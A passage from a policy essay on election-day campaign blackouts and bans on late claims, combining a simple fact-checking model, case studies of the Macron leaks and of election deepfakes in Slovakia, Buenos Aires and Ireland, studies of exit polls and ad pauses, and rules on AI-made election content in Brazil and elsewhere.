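Mills's editorial illustrates both sides of the dispute. It criticised the city's mayor for saying that, whatever the result, he would order city employees not to give news to the *Post-Herald* or a rival paper. Because it was partly a response to something the mayor had apparently just said, it was the kind of speech Black wanted to protect. But the mayor had only hours to answer the attack, which was Alabama's concern.

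The law affected more than one editor. Justice William O. Douglas cited newspaper associations that told the Court there had been no editorial comment on election day in Alabama since November 1962, three and a half years before the ruling.

Black gave another ground for the decision, writing that no test of reasonableness could save a law that made it a crime for an editor to urge people to vote one way or another. So a more carefully designed ban on election-day editorials would probably have failed too. The ruling left open what a state could forbid around polling places. In 1992, the Court upheld a Tennessee law against campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place entrance, as Middle Tennessee State University's *Burson v. Freeman* (2009) explains. That law restricts where people campaign, so a newspaper can still print a reply on election day.

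### Banning new claims without banning replies

Alabama's ban stopped accusations and answers at the same moment. To see why that matters, suppose that checkers expose fakes at a rate of 0.5 a day. The chance that a fake is still unexposed after t days is then e^(−0.5t), which is 61% after one day and 37% after two. Suppose also that the sender releases the fake at the last moment the law allows.

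| Rule | Last moment for a new claim | Time for checkers to publish | Chance that a fake reaches the vote unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | Just before the vote | Almost none | About 100% |
| Two-day ban on claims and replies | Two days before | None | 100% |
| One-day ban on new claims | One day before | One day | 61% |
| Two-day ban on new claims | Two days before | Two days | 37% |

The two-day ban on new claims helps only because fact-checkers can keep publishing. If the law stops them from publishing too, they may find that a claim is false but can't tell voters.

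A blackout that bans replies could even make matters worse. Without a blackout, the sender of a fake has to choose between releasing it early, so it has time to spread, and releasing it late, so checkers have no time to respond. If a blackout covers replies, the sender can release the fake just before it starts and get both advantages. People will keep discussing the claim in private, and some will repost it illegally, while the newspapers that might have corrected it stay quiet.

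The 37% depends on the assumed speed of checking. At a rate of 0.5 a day, checkers expose half of all fakes within 33 hours. That is slower than the 18-hour median for public Community Notes on X, but most proposed notes never reach a verdict. If exposure took twelve days on average, about as long as it took for the Bush documents, 85% of fakes would remain unexposed after a two-day ban. The ban is therefore most useful against claims that checkers can disprove in a day or two, though many voters may never see the correction.

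France has a rule that comes close to banning only new claims. Since 2011, article L. 48-2 of its electoral code has forbidden raising a new point of controversy too late for opponents to reply usefully before the campaign ends, as three French lawyers, Aderno, Chevandier and Ramel (2019), explain. France also has an ordinary campaign silence, which for the municipal elections of March 2026 began at midnight at the start of the Saturday before the vote, according to La Vie communale's *La propagande électorale*. Without article L. 48-2, a candidate could lawfully make an accusation late on Friday and leave an opponent unable to campaign against it on Saturday, which is the problem Black saw in Alabama.

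But the French rule sets no fixed deadline for new claims. A serious accusation might take two days to answer and a trivial one an hour, so someone has to judge each case, usually after the election. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, judges reviewing defamatory attacks consider the margin of victory and whether the candidate had a chance to respond. The possibility of losing a seat in court may deter a candidate, but it doesn't help voters who have already believed the accusation.

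A fixed cutoff would be easier to apply only if people could tell which claims were new. This is simple for opinion polls, as in Canada's former ban on new ones, but harder for accusations. A candidate who says that a recording is fake may add that a rival's staff made it, which is both a reply and a new claim. Allowing such statements lets campaigns present new attacks as replies, but forbidding them may block an important part of a truthful defence.

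### What a ban on new claims would cost

Even a well-designed ban would stop true stories that emerge too late. In the model, good senders publish as soon as they have something, and for some that is in the last few days. A corrupt candidate would benefit from the delay just as a falsely accused one would.

If new claims are banned in the last ten days of the model's 100-day campaign but checkers can still publish, the share of bad senders who release a fake before the vote falls from 28% to 21%. The share of good senders who get a true story out falls from 63% to 59%. The ban stops more fakes than true stories, but it leaves voters about 0.1% worse off on the model's measure of how well they choose. They already distrusted most late claims, so they gain little from losing the fakes, and they also lose some true information. In this version of the model, a ban of any length leaves voters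 no better off.

In their 2016 draft, Gratton and colleagues similarly wrote that voters would probably be best off with no blackout under a wide range of conditions. They dropped that sentence from the 2017 manuscript and said only that their model could help evaluate blackout laws.

The result depends on voters discounting late claims correctly. If they accept fakes as readily as Brody assumes, a fake that the ban keeps out, or that checkers expose in the extra time, would otherwise have misled them. The case for banning new claims therefore depends largely on how suspicious voters already are of late surprises. If they are very suspicious, the ban removes claims that few would have believed. It could prevent real harm when voters are more trusting, though it would still delay true stories.

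The ban also has to deter the people making the claims. A candidate or newspaper that breaks the law has something to lose, but an anonymous account or a foreign intelligence service may not. Voters could not identify the sources behind the leak of Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails in 2017 or a fake recording in Slovakia in 2023. A ban might still help indirectly against such sources. If reputable people with true stories publish before the cutoff, a claim that first appears after it is more likely to come from someone who ignores the law, so voters have more reason to doubt it. This would work only if voters knew about the rule, and an honest whistleblower who found evidence the day before the vote would face the same doubt.

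## Four elections in which late material met a blackout

In four elections between 2017 and 2025, someone released stolen or invented material about a candidate in the last three days before the vote. The blackout was about to begin in France and had already begun in Slovakia and Buenos Aires, while Ireland had abolished its blackout the year before. The records are detailed enough to compare when the material came out, who corrected it and how quickly.

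### France: three hours before the silence

Emmanuel Macron faced Marine Le Pen in the run-off of France's presidential election on Sunday 7 May 2017. On the Friday evening before the vote, links to 15 gigabytes of his campaign's files, including 21,075 emails, began to circulate. Hackers had broken into the accounts of at least five of his colleagues. Jeangène Vilmer (2019) reconstructed the events of that evening in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*, written for the Atlantic Council (an American think tank) and the French armed forces ministry's research institute.

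The links appeared on a file-sharing site at 7:59pm and on 4chan, an anonymous forum, at 8:35pm. Jack Posobiec, an American activist, tweeted them with the hashtag #MacronLeaks at 8:49pm, and WikiLeaks followed at 9:31pm. The blackout began at midnight and lasted until the last polls closed at 8pm on Sunday. During those 44 hours, candidates could not make public statements or give interviews, and nobody could send election propaganda to the public electronically.

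Macron's team alerted the broadcasting regulator at 10pm. At 11:30pm the regulator emailed radio and television stations, asking them not to pass on election information from online platforms. The campaign published a statement at 11:56pm, four minutes before the blackout began. It said hackers had stolen the files and the people circulating them had added many fakes. On Saturday the commission overseeing the election campaign asked the media not to report what the files contained, and most traditional outlets agreed to wait. *Le Monde* told readers it would publish any revelations once it had investigated them.

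Nobody could have checked 15 gigabytes in a weekend, with or without a blackout. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* suggests that the leakers took advantage of this by releasing everything at once. A journalist who spent a year on the files estimated that about 80% were genuine. The campaign had planted some of the fakes to waste the hackers' time. One of Macron's colleagues later admitted that the obvious forgeries had helped the team pass off real emails as fake, including one in which a manager wrote about laying off as many staff as possible after 5 May. So the campaign's account was also partly misleading, and journalists who had agreed to leave the emails alone could not challenge it before the vote.

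Facebook and Twitter suspended several accounts that weekend, but the emails remained available, and WikiLeaks later published them as an archive. Macron won 66.1% of the vote, a lead of 32 points. Polls had put him 20 to 25 points ahead, so there is no sign that the leak reduced his support. However, gains from other events in the final week, such as Wednesday's televised debate, may have offset a small loss.

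### Slovakia: twelve hours into the silence

Slovakia voted on Saturday 30 September 2023. The silence began at midnight at the end of Wednesday, as Bednárik told public radio listeners in *Moratorium begins today at midnight*. At 10:04 on Thursday morning, someone created a video with audio of a fabricated conversation, in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes from Roma communities. The other voice seemed to belong to Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*.

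Under the version of Slovakia's campaign law in force in 2022 (Národná rada Slovenskej republiky, *Zákon o volebnej kampani*, 2014), a party that campaigned during the silence faced a fine of €30,000 to €300,000, and broadcasters, newspapers and news agencies could not publish information for or against a candidate. The media restriction did not apply to internet broadcasting, and Bednárik reported that unpaid social media posts by parties and candidates did not count as campaigning. The exemption for unpaid posts may be narrower than it sounds. In a 2025 case about a village mayor, the Supreme Administrative Court of the Slovak Republic found that a candidate had broken the silence by messaging voters directly (*SMS messages and social media messages addressed to voters*).

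Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted the video on the messaging app Telegram at 12:05pm on Thursday. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, put it on Facebook at about 3:05pm. *Fake Voices of Europe*, a reconstruction by the International Press Institute and the German newspaper *taz*, gives the times of the responses. *Denník N* called the video a hoax at 3:58pm, and the police warned of manipulated recordings at 4:41pm. The news agency AFP, which fact-checks Facebook posts for Meta, published a detailed analysis at 9:51pm.

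AFP's check took six hours because it had to examine the audio as well as ask the two people whether they had said these things. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) explains that the fact-checker Robert Barca knew of no affordable, reliable tool for detecting AI-made audio, so he consulted experts and picked out passages where the intonation sounded unnatural. By the time the check was done, almost seven hours had passed since Marček's post. If the video spread like the misleading posts on X, which got half of their reposts in the first 6.25 hours, slightly more than half of its spread had already happened.

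Facebook labelled the video as false that day but left Marček's copies up. Other platforms blocked or deleted copies after Slovakia's media regulator alerted them, but Telegram left the video online. Barca counted more than 100,000 views, about half of them through Marček's two accounts, and mentioned another 30,000 from one Instagram post.

Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9% of the vote. Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18%. Some press coverage attributed Smer's win to the fake recording, including The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), which stated that it had "swung" the result. Part of the case for a swing was that exit polls had shown Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, disagree and suggest that the polls missed Fico supporters who distrusted pollsters and would not talk to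 them. Exit polls also question people who have just voted, so they would already include any votes the recording had changed, and a gap between them and the count points to a polling error.

The polls taken before the recording do not show an upset either. Democracy Reporting International's *Parliamentary Elections in Slovakia and the Rule of Law* (2023) described the two parties as neck and neck, with Smer ahead. Smer won by nearly 150,000 votes. Even if each of the recording's roughly 130,000 views had come from a different voter, more than half of those voters would have had to switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's to produce that margin.

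The recording may have had a smaller effect. View counts leave out chain emails and private messages, and De Nadal and Jančárik themselves warn that researchers may underestimate what spreads there. They also found that more than half of Slovaks already believed stories about election manipulation, so listeners may have heard only what they already thought, or they may have been unusually ready to believe the recording. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the audio brought disenchanted voters to the polls, but calls its analysis speculative.

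### Buenos Aires: a court order before dawn

The city of Buenos Aires elected part of its legislature on Sunday 18 May 2025. The day before, during the campaign silence, a video on X seemed to show former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and backing Manuel Adorni, President Javier Milei's spokesman. A newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5228* (2025) traced the fake video to accounts linked to the presidential palace.

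Macri posted a denial on X at 10:14pm, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's link. His party's lawyers complained to the city's electoral court at 10:57pm, and the last of its three judges signed an order at 2:48am. The order, Tribunal Electoral's *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), required X to delete the posts within two hours of receiving notice, but the court left the complainants to write and deliver that notice. Even if they had delivered it immediately, X would have had until 4:48am, about three hours before the polls opened. Whether X complied is unclear.

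The judges could move this quickly because the claim was easy to check. A candidate who withdraws has to tell the authorities, and the court had no resignation on file. The court also had Macri's denial. It did not commission a technical analysis of the video, and it accepted the provisional certainty required at such an early stage of a case. Most of the remaining delay was therefore in the response.

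The lawyers had complained that the video broke the election silence, but that played little part in the decision. The judges ordered the removal because the posts were false and could mislead voters. They sent the complaint to prosecutors to decide whether to take further action.

Adorni's list won with about 30% of the vote, while Lospennato's came third with about 16%. The video may have lost Lospennato some votes, but a gap of that size almost certainly had other causes. The order did not end the tactic. Before Argentina's national legislative elections that October, the fact-checkers at Chequeado (2025) found a fake video of another candidate, Jorge Taiana, announcing his withdrawal, in which his teeth changed from frame to frame. Like the Macri video, it came out hours before the vote. Brazil's later limits on AI-made content close to a vote may be partly a response to what happened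 in Buenos Aires.

### Ireland: a fake news bulletin, and no silence

Ireland elected its president on Friday 24 October 2025. Late on Tuesday, after a televised debate, a video appeared that imitated the evening news of RTÉ, the public broadcaster. *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation* (Culloty, 2025) describes a fake version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announcing that Catherine Connolly had left the race, and a fake Connolly confirming it. Viewers had some reason to believe it, because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn earlier that month, too late to take his name off the ballot.

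Connolly called the video false and malicious the next day. Meta removed it under its policy against impersonation, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), and the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, reminded the platform of its duties under EU law. Google took down a YouTube account called "RTÉ News AI". The video had more than 30,000 views before its removal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*. A lawyer from that firm said in the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’* (2025) that meaningful legal action over such videos was difficult under Irish law. The quick removal therefore depended more on company policy than on the courts' powers.

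Irish broadcasters were free to report all this. Their new duty to take additional care with late stories started only at 7am on Thursday, and RTÉ's early evening news discussed the fake on Wednesday. The old blackout would have made little difference, because it would have begun only at 2pm on Thursday, more than a day and a half after the video appeared. Ireland is therefore a weak test of what happens without a blackout, and a fake released on Thursday night would have been a much better one.

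Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes. In the last Irish Times poll before the video, she had 38%, almost twice her rival's share, and many voters were undecided. As in France, any harm was too small to see in the result.

### What the silence slowed

| Election | Time from release to polls opening | Silence at the time of release | First public denial | Result for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
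| France | About 35 hours | Three hours away | After about three hours | Won by 32 points |
| Slovakia | About 43 hours | Twelve hours old | After almost four hours | Lost by 5 points |
| Buenos Aires | At least 10 hours | In force | By 10:14pm the same day | Came third |
| Ireland | More than two days | None | The next day | Won by 34 points |

The silence did little to slow the false or stolen material on social media. The hashtag #MacronLeaks appeared in 47,000 tweets in its first three and a half hours, which ended just after midnight, and in almost half a million within a day, so about nine tenths of that day's tweets came after the French silence had begun. Many of the tweets mocked the leak or linked it to Russia, so the total doesn't measure how many people believed it, but there would have been far fewer tweets after midnight if the rule had kept people quiet. The Slovak and Argentine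 fakes both appeared after the silence had started.

The French press did hold back, which kept the emails away from people who did not use Twitter. It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the blackout, and editors might have held back without it. Two official bodies had asked them to, the files were too large to check in time, and *Le Monde* also said that it did not want anonymous actors to manipulate it.

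The blackouts affected corrections unevenly. Macron's campaign could not respond after midnight, but researchers abroad kept working and within hours had shown who was spreading the hashtag. In Slovakia, the law applied to the newspapers and broadcasters best placed to reach people who had seen the recording, and a report that cleared Šimečka could count as information in a candidate's favour. *Denník N*, the police and AFP published corrections anyway. Voters who had seen the video on Facebook and relied on television for news were the most likely to miss them. But the blackout also kept television from spreading the fake to a new audience, and nobody has measured which effect mattered more. In Buenos Aires, Macri kept denouncing the video in public on polling day.

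A forgery from the same French campaign shows what the press could do without a blackout. At 7pm on Wednesday 3 May, two hours before the final debate, someone posted two documents on 4chan that suggested Macron had a secret offshore account. Le Pen hinted at the story on air just before 11pm. Journalists soon showed that the documents were fabricated, more than two days before the vote. But two forged documents are far easier to check than 21,075 emails, so the size of the leak may explain more of the difference than the blackout does.

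### Why France counts as a success and Slovakia as a failure

France and Slovakia both had a first denial within four hours, and Slovakia had more time left before the polls opened, so the speed of the response doesn't distinguish the two cases. The French attack is usually judged a failure because Macron won, and the Slovak one a success because Šimečka lost. Jeangène Vilmer says he calls the French operation a failure because the attackers didn't get the result they wanted. By that standard, almost any attack on a candidate with a 20-point lead will fail, and an attack on one who is slightly behind will probably seem to work, even if neither changes any votes.

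The French success has several other explanations. One is that France was prepared. Its cybersecurity agency held a workshop for political parties in October 2016 and visited Macron's headquarters the following February. His staff assumed that hackers would get into their email, so they used it for routine matters and discussed anything sensitive face to face. The material was also weak. Journalists who went through the emails after the election found nothing illegal, and some of the forgeries, including one about buying drugs for "the boss", were too crude to convince many people. The hashtag was in English, and American accounts did much of the early spreading. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, thought the leak had come too late to matter.

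These explanations overlap, since careful staff write dull emails. They also suggest that press restraint mattered less than it first seems. If the emails held nothing damaging, accurate reporting would have done Macron little harm, and the restraint mainly prevented rushed or mistaken stories. But if the files had contained proof of a crime, the same restraint would have kept it from voters until after they had chosen a president. The editors who agreed to wait on Friday night did not know whether the files contained anything that serious.

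Jeangène Vilmer accepts that Macron would probably have won even if everyone had been less prepared, and warns that a similar operation could decide a closer race. His study lists the blackout among the things that helped France. But he also says the timing of the leak hurt both sides, because it left Macron unable to defend himself and gave the attackers little time to spread their story. Slovakia's blackout looks worse mainly because the race was closer, the accusation was specific and more of the public was ready to believe it, none of which the blackout caused.

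Four cases cannot establish whether a blackout helps or harms, or whether any of this material changed a result. The cases differ in too many ways, and no one can observe how the French run-off would have gone without a blackout, or the Slovak election without the recording. They are also four of the best-known cases, and any such list would omit fakes that nobody exposed or that nobody shared. Estimating an effect requires studies of many elections, or experiments in which researchers control who sees what.

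## What studies measure about blackouts and late information

No study seems to have isolated the effect of a campaign silence on turnout, vote choice or belief in false claims. A silence usually covers a whole country at once, so there are no comparable voters outside it. Countries rarely change the rule, and when one does, as Ireland did in 2024, the elections before and after the change differ in candidates and issues.

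Evidence on how candidates behave is easier to find. *A Bi-level assessment of Twitter in predicting the results of an election* (2022) counted candidates' tweets over the 18 days before Delhi's 2020 election. Candidates from all three parties tweeted little on the last day, probably because the law forbade campaigning that day. The tweet counts can't show whether voters behaved differently.

Researchers know more about how voters respond to three kinds of late information, namely early results, opinion polls and paid advertisements. The polls and forecasts in these studies were honest and mostly accurate, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about late falsehoods.

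### Voters who already know the result

Before 2005, French citizens in five territories in the Americas and the Pacific, including Martinique and French Polynesia, voted for president on the same Sunday as the mainland but several hours later. At 8pm in Paris, television channels announced forecasts that came within one percentage point of each leading candidate's final share. Voters in French Polynesia could know the result by 9am, with the day's voting still ahead of them. A reform that took effect in 2005 moved voting in these territories to Saturday.

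Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used the reform to estimate how knowing the result affects turnout. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the five western territories, but only from 55% to 64% in four eastern ones, which had always voted before the result came out. They estimated from the difference between these rises that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 points. Other versions of the calculation, some of which included more elections and a comparison with the mainland, gave estimates between 6 and 18 points.

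Turnout in parliamentary elections, where each territory chooses its own members regardless of how the mainland votes, did not change significantly. This is some evidence that Saturday voting did not raise turnout by itself, but the check is imprecise. One version shows a rise of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 5.

Morton and colleagues also concluded that people who did vote were more likely to back the winner if they knew who it was. The evidence for this is much weaker. They compared how closely the western territories followed the mainland before and after the reform, but their data included only two elections after it, with two rounds each, so the later trend rests on four mainland results.

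The fall in turnout supports an embargo on results, but not as a protection against false information, because the forecasts were right. The western territories also had only about 1.5% of the electorate, so people there could reasonably conclude that their votes would change nothing. The fall fits the expert testimony in Canada's *Bryan* case that early results affect turnout only if they reveal who has won or will win.

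A partial leak seems to have a smaller effect. During the 2017 run-off between Macron and Le Pen, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before French polling stations closed. In *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections*, Grillo and Raiber (2024) compared turnout at different hours with turnout in the first round and in other elections. They estimated that the leak cut turnout by 1.1 points, and by more near the Belgian border. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison used. A 2022 working paper, *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections*, put the drop at 3 to 4 points but noted similar trends in earlier elections. The leak may also have reduced Macron's lead by up to a point, the opposite of what would happen if voters followed the winner.

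### Polls that change votes

Late information can also change whom people vote for. On Sunday 12 April 2026, election materials did not reach 13 polling places in southern Lima in time for Peru's general election. The authorities let the 55,261 voters registered there vote on Monday instead. By then, two polling firms had published exit-poll estimates, and some official results were out. The exit polls were the first polls in Peru's media since a ban began on 6 April. The authorities kept campaign restrictions in force at the delayed polling places and urged people not to spread polls.

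The top two presidential candidates would go through to a run-off. Both firms put Keiko Fujimori first but disagreed about who was second. In *Information and voting*, Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026) matched the 13 polling places with 39 others in the same part of the city that had voted on Sunday and had similar past results, ages, education and living standards.

| Candidate | Datum exit poll | Ipsos exit poll | Estimated change among Monday voters |
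|---|---|---|---|
| Keiko Fujimori | 16.5% | 16.6% | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Rafael López Aliaga | 12.8% | 11.0% | +3.9 |
| Jorge Nieto | 11.6% | 10.7% | +11.2 |
| Ricardo Belmont | 10.5% | 11.8% | −2.8 |
| Roberto Sánchez | 10.0% | 12.1% | +1.2 |
| Alfonso López Chau | 8.6% | 7.1% | −2.9 |
| Carlos Álvarez | 7.1% | 7.0% | −4.4 |
| All others | 22.9% | 23.7% | −9.9 |

The changes are in percentage points of all registered voters. In general, voters moved towards candidates who could still come second and away from those who couldn't. But neither firm ranked Nieto second, so the rankings alone don't explain why he gained most. Belmont lost support even though Ipsos ranked him third, perhaps because of news reports that he had not turned up to vote and might be ill.

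The delay affected more than what voters knew. Monday was a working day, officials had made announcements about exempting people there from the fine for not voting, and abstention was about 5.8 points higher. Higher abstention can't explain Nieto's gain, because the vote shares are percentages of all registered voters, but anger about the delay might explain some of it. The sample is also small, with thirteen polling places in three districts.

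If information did cause most of the shift, the exit polls helped people avoid voting for a candidate with no chance, and a ban on late polls would withhold that kind of help from everyone. But Sánchez reached the run-off, so one of the two firms had the wrong candidate in second place, and an honest error could have steered voters too. The week without polls may also have made the first new figures more influential.

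Brazil had a similar accident in 2018, when delays led some people to vote after official tallies had begun to appear. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) reports that Araújo and Gatto found these voters gave more support to the frontrunner and less to losing candidates.

Voting without late information has its own drawback. In California's 2008 presidential primary, some small precincts had to vote by post, while voters elsewhere could wait until election day. Meredith and Malhotra, as recounted by Morton and colleagues, found that candidates who had withdrawn before election day did significantly better in the postal precincts, presumably because some people had sent off their ballots before the withdrawals.

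Swiss referendums show how quickly voters can react to a poll. Switzerland bans the release of polls in the last ten days before a vote, so the final national poll usually comes out eleven days before. The canton of Geneva, where about 90% of voters use the post, records how many ballots arrive each day. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) matched poll release dates with these daily counts for 52 voting days. When the final poll gave the losing side 7.65 points more support (one standard deviation), turnout was about 0.4 points higher on each of the next three days. There was no such difference before the poll came out. Newspaper advertising also increased after close polls, but only on the third day, too late to explain the higher turnout on the first two.

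Earlier field experiments found no effect on turnout from telling people how close an election was. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the control groups may have learned how close the race was from the news.

Close polls seem to bring out especially supporters of the losing side. Bursztyn and colleagues used this pattern to simulate 57 referendums held between 1998 and 2019. If every poll had shown an average gap, 61% to 39%, three results would have changed, including two votes to restrict immigration. If every poll had instead been one standard deviation closer, four other results would have changed. The first simulation approximates a complete poll ban only if voters without polls would still know which side was behind and assume an average gap.

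A poll ban could therefore change who wins without stopping any false claims. The second simulation gives some support to Justice Gonthier's concern, in Canada's poll case, about late polls that nobody had time to examine. But a poll would have to be wrong by almost eight points to have an effect that large, and an error of that size would often stand out from earlier polls.

### Pauses in political advertising

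Facebook has tried something close to a ban on new claims. According to Illuminating (2020), a Syracuse University project, it accepted no new advertisements about social issues, elections or politics in the US between 27 October and 3 November 2020. On 4 November it suspended all such advertisements, including old ones, to reduce confusion after the vote. Its parent company, Meta (2024), again blocked new ones from 29 October 2024 and extended the block past election day. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that old advertisements could keep running after the polls closed this time.

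For the 2026 midterms, Meta (2026) announced another block on new political ads in the final week, because "there may not be enough time to contest new claims made in ads." Ads that have already appeared before the deadline are exempt, so a campaign can run an attack ad in the last week if it has shown the ad to one person beforehand. But Meta puts political ads in a public library, which gives reporters and opponents about a week to find the attack and answer it.

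The block has a milder form of the flaw that Justice Black saw in Alabama's law. In the final week, a candidate can't buy a new advertisement to answer an attack, but can still reply in ordinary posts.

No study seems to have measured whether these pauses kept false claims from voters or changed any votes. The closest evidence comes from an experiment before the 2020 election. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks, they replaced all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other ads.

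The study found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, opinions of the candidates or turnout. It ruled out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge, polarisation and trust. By comparison, college graduates in the study scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on political knowledge than other participants.

The experiment found no effect partly because parties mostly showed advertisements to their own supporters. On Facebook, 46% of presidential advertisements asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. The experiment also could not test the effect of a surprise advertisement in the final week, because Facebook's block on new advertisements applied to everyone by then, including the participants who still saw political advertising. Its null result therefore doesn't show that the block was unnecessary.

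An effect too small for this experiment to detect could still decide a close race. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers calculated that an extra $1,000 of advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes. Even a tenth of that would give a campaign 3,000 net votes for every million dollars spent.

*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) describes an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook or Instagram before the election. Those who stopped using Facebook knew less about general news and may have believed less online misinformation. They also took less part in politics, mainly online. A broad campaign silence, like the experiment, removes much more than advertisements, so these results suggest that a silence people obeyed would deprive them of some true information as well as false. However, a day or two without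 campaigning is a much smaller change than leaving a platform.

### How much there is to protect voters from

A blackout can prevent little harm if late fakes rarely change votes. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They conclude that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more in the 2024 elections, despite forecasts of an AI disaster.

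Simon and Altay's argument is mostly about voters rather than technology. Voters already have loyalties and interests that one more message rarely changes, and any message competes with many others for their attention. Simon and Altay cite a review by Kalla and Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine further experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. An eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters affected turnout only slightly. If professional campaigns with large budgets achieve so little, we should not expect a fake recording to achieve much more.

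The same research weakens the objection that blackouts block corrections. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs, but Simon and Altay note that they have a negligible effect on how people feel about candidates or intend to vote. Blocking corrections may therefore change few votes, though it would still leave voters misinformed, which is a harm in itself.

Simon and Altay are probably right about fakes that try to make people dislike a candidate, at least in elections where most voters have already chosen a side. Their argument is less convincing for claims about who is still in the race. The Peruvian estimates suggest that many voters will change their vote when they learn who can win, even if their opinion of the candidates stays the same. The fake videos in Buenos Aires and Ireland exploited this by announcing that a candidate had withdrawn. However, Peru's exit polls came from well-known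 firms and dominated the news, while a fake video may reach only a few tens of thousands of people before someone exposes it.

A false claim that a candidate has withdrawn is also easy to check, as the court in Buenos Aires found. Fast correction may therefore work best against the late fakes most likely to change votes, and it doesn't require silencing anyone else.

Simon and Altay's evidence comes from elections up to 2024, so it doesn't cover the 2026 US midterms or the AI tools available to campaigns that year. Better tools might make fakes more convincing or cheaper to produce, but they don't make voters less attached to their parties.

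### How to test a blackout directly

A country could test blackout rules most directly by varying them at random. Before local elections, a parliament could authorise a draw to assign each municipality no blackout, a two-day ban on all campaigning, or a two-day ban on new accusations that still allowed replies. Local elections suit this better than national ones because a national broadcast would reach every group. Researchers would compare turnout and results, and survey voters just after the polls closed about true and false claims from the last week. They would also record when each claim first appeared, since a ban may merely lead campaigns to attack a day earlier.

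The number of municipalities needed in each group is roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference the researchers want to detect and σ is how much turnout varies between similar municipalities after allowing for past elections. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 3 points and δ is 1 point, each group needs 144 municipalities, which is feasible in many countries.

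Measuring protection against late fakes would be far harder, because most local elections have no late fakes. Suppose that a damaging fake appears in one municipality in twenty, and that the ban prevents its target from losing two points of the vote. The average benefit per municipality is then only 0.1 points. With the same σ for vote shares, each group would need 14,400 municipalities, more than most countries have. A trial could therefore measure what a silence does in ordinary elections, including its harms, without showing whether it helps in the rare cases that are supposed to justify it.

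Meta could run a cheaper test by applying its final-week block only in randomly chosen areas. Meta would learn how many new claims the block keeps out, how many replies it prevents, and whether it changes what voters believe. Choosing areas instead of individual users would also capture the effect of what people pass on to their neighbours. The results would apply only to paid advertising on Meta's platforms.

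To measure protection against fakes, researchers would need to control the false claims. Planting them in a real election would be unethical, but several thousand volunteers could follow an invented campaign on a mock news feed for two weeks and then vote. Some would see a false accusation on a random day, under one of the three rules, and a comparison group would never see it. Comparing the groups' votes would show how much damage the accusation did under each rule. Other volunteers should play the rival campaigns and choose when to release the accusation because, if Gratton and colleagues' model is right, a ban changes when people lie as well as whether voters believe them.

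## Rules against AI-made content close to a vote

Brazil, South Korea, India and more than half of the US states have adopted rules on deceptive AI-made content that apply during elections, without waiting for such trials. France has had a fast court procedure against false claims of every kind since 2018.

Most of these rules use one of two methods. Some ban a type of content for a set period, so an authority needs to establish what the content is and when it appeared, but not whether it is false. This avoids much of the verification lag but also blocks honest material. Others let an authority order content removed once it has found the content false or unlawful. That spares honest material, but it only helps if the finding can be made before the vote.

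| Place | Rule | When it applies | What an authority must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Ban on new AI-made content showing candidates or public figures | From 72 hours before the end of voting to 24 hours after | AI made or altered it |
| South Korea | Ban on realistic AI-made campaign material | Last 90 days | AI made it, it looks real and it is campaigning |
| California (2024 law) | Ban on deceptive AI-made content about candidates | Last 120 days | It is deceptive and likely to harm the candidate, and the sender knew or did not care that it was false |
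| France | Court order to stop a false claim from spreading | About three months before the vote | The claim is plainly false, could distort the vote, and is spreading deliberately, artificially and on a large scale |
| India | Removal within three hours of an order | All year | It is unlawful |

### Brazil's four days

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the detailed rules for elections and judges disputes about them. On 2 March 2026, it unanimously approved new limits on AI for that October's general election, as Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*.

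TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids anyone to publish, republish or pay to promote new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. Read literally, the ban starts 72 hours before voting ends and lasts until 24 hours after. Brazilian polls close at 5pm on Sunday, Brasília time, so the ban runs from 5pm on Thursday to 5pm on Monday. Platforms must remove offending content immediately, either on their own initiative or when a court orders it.

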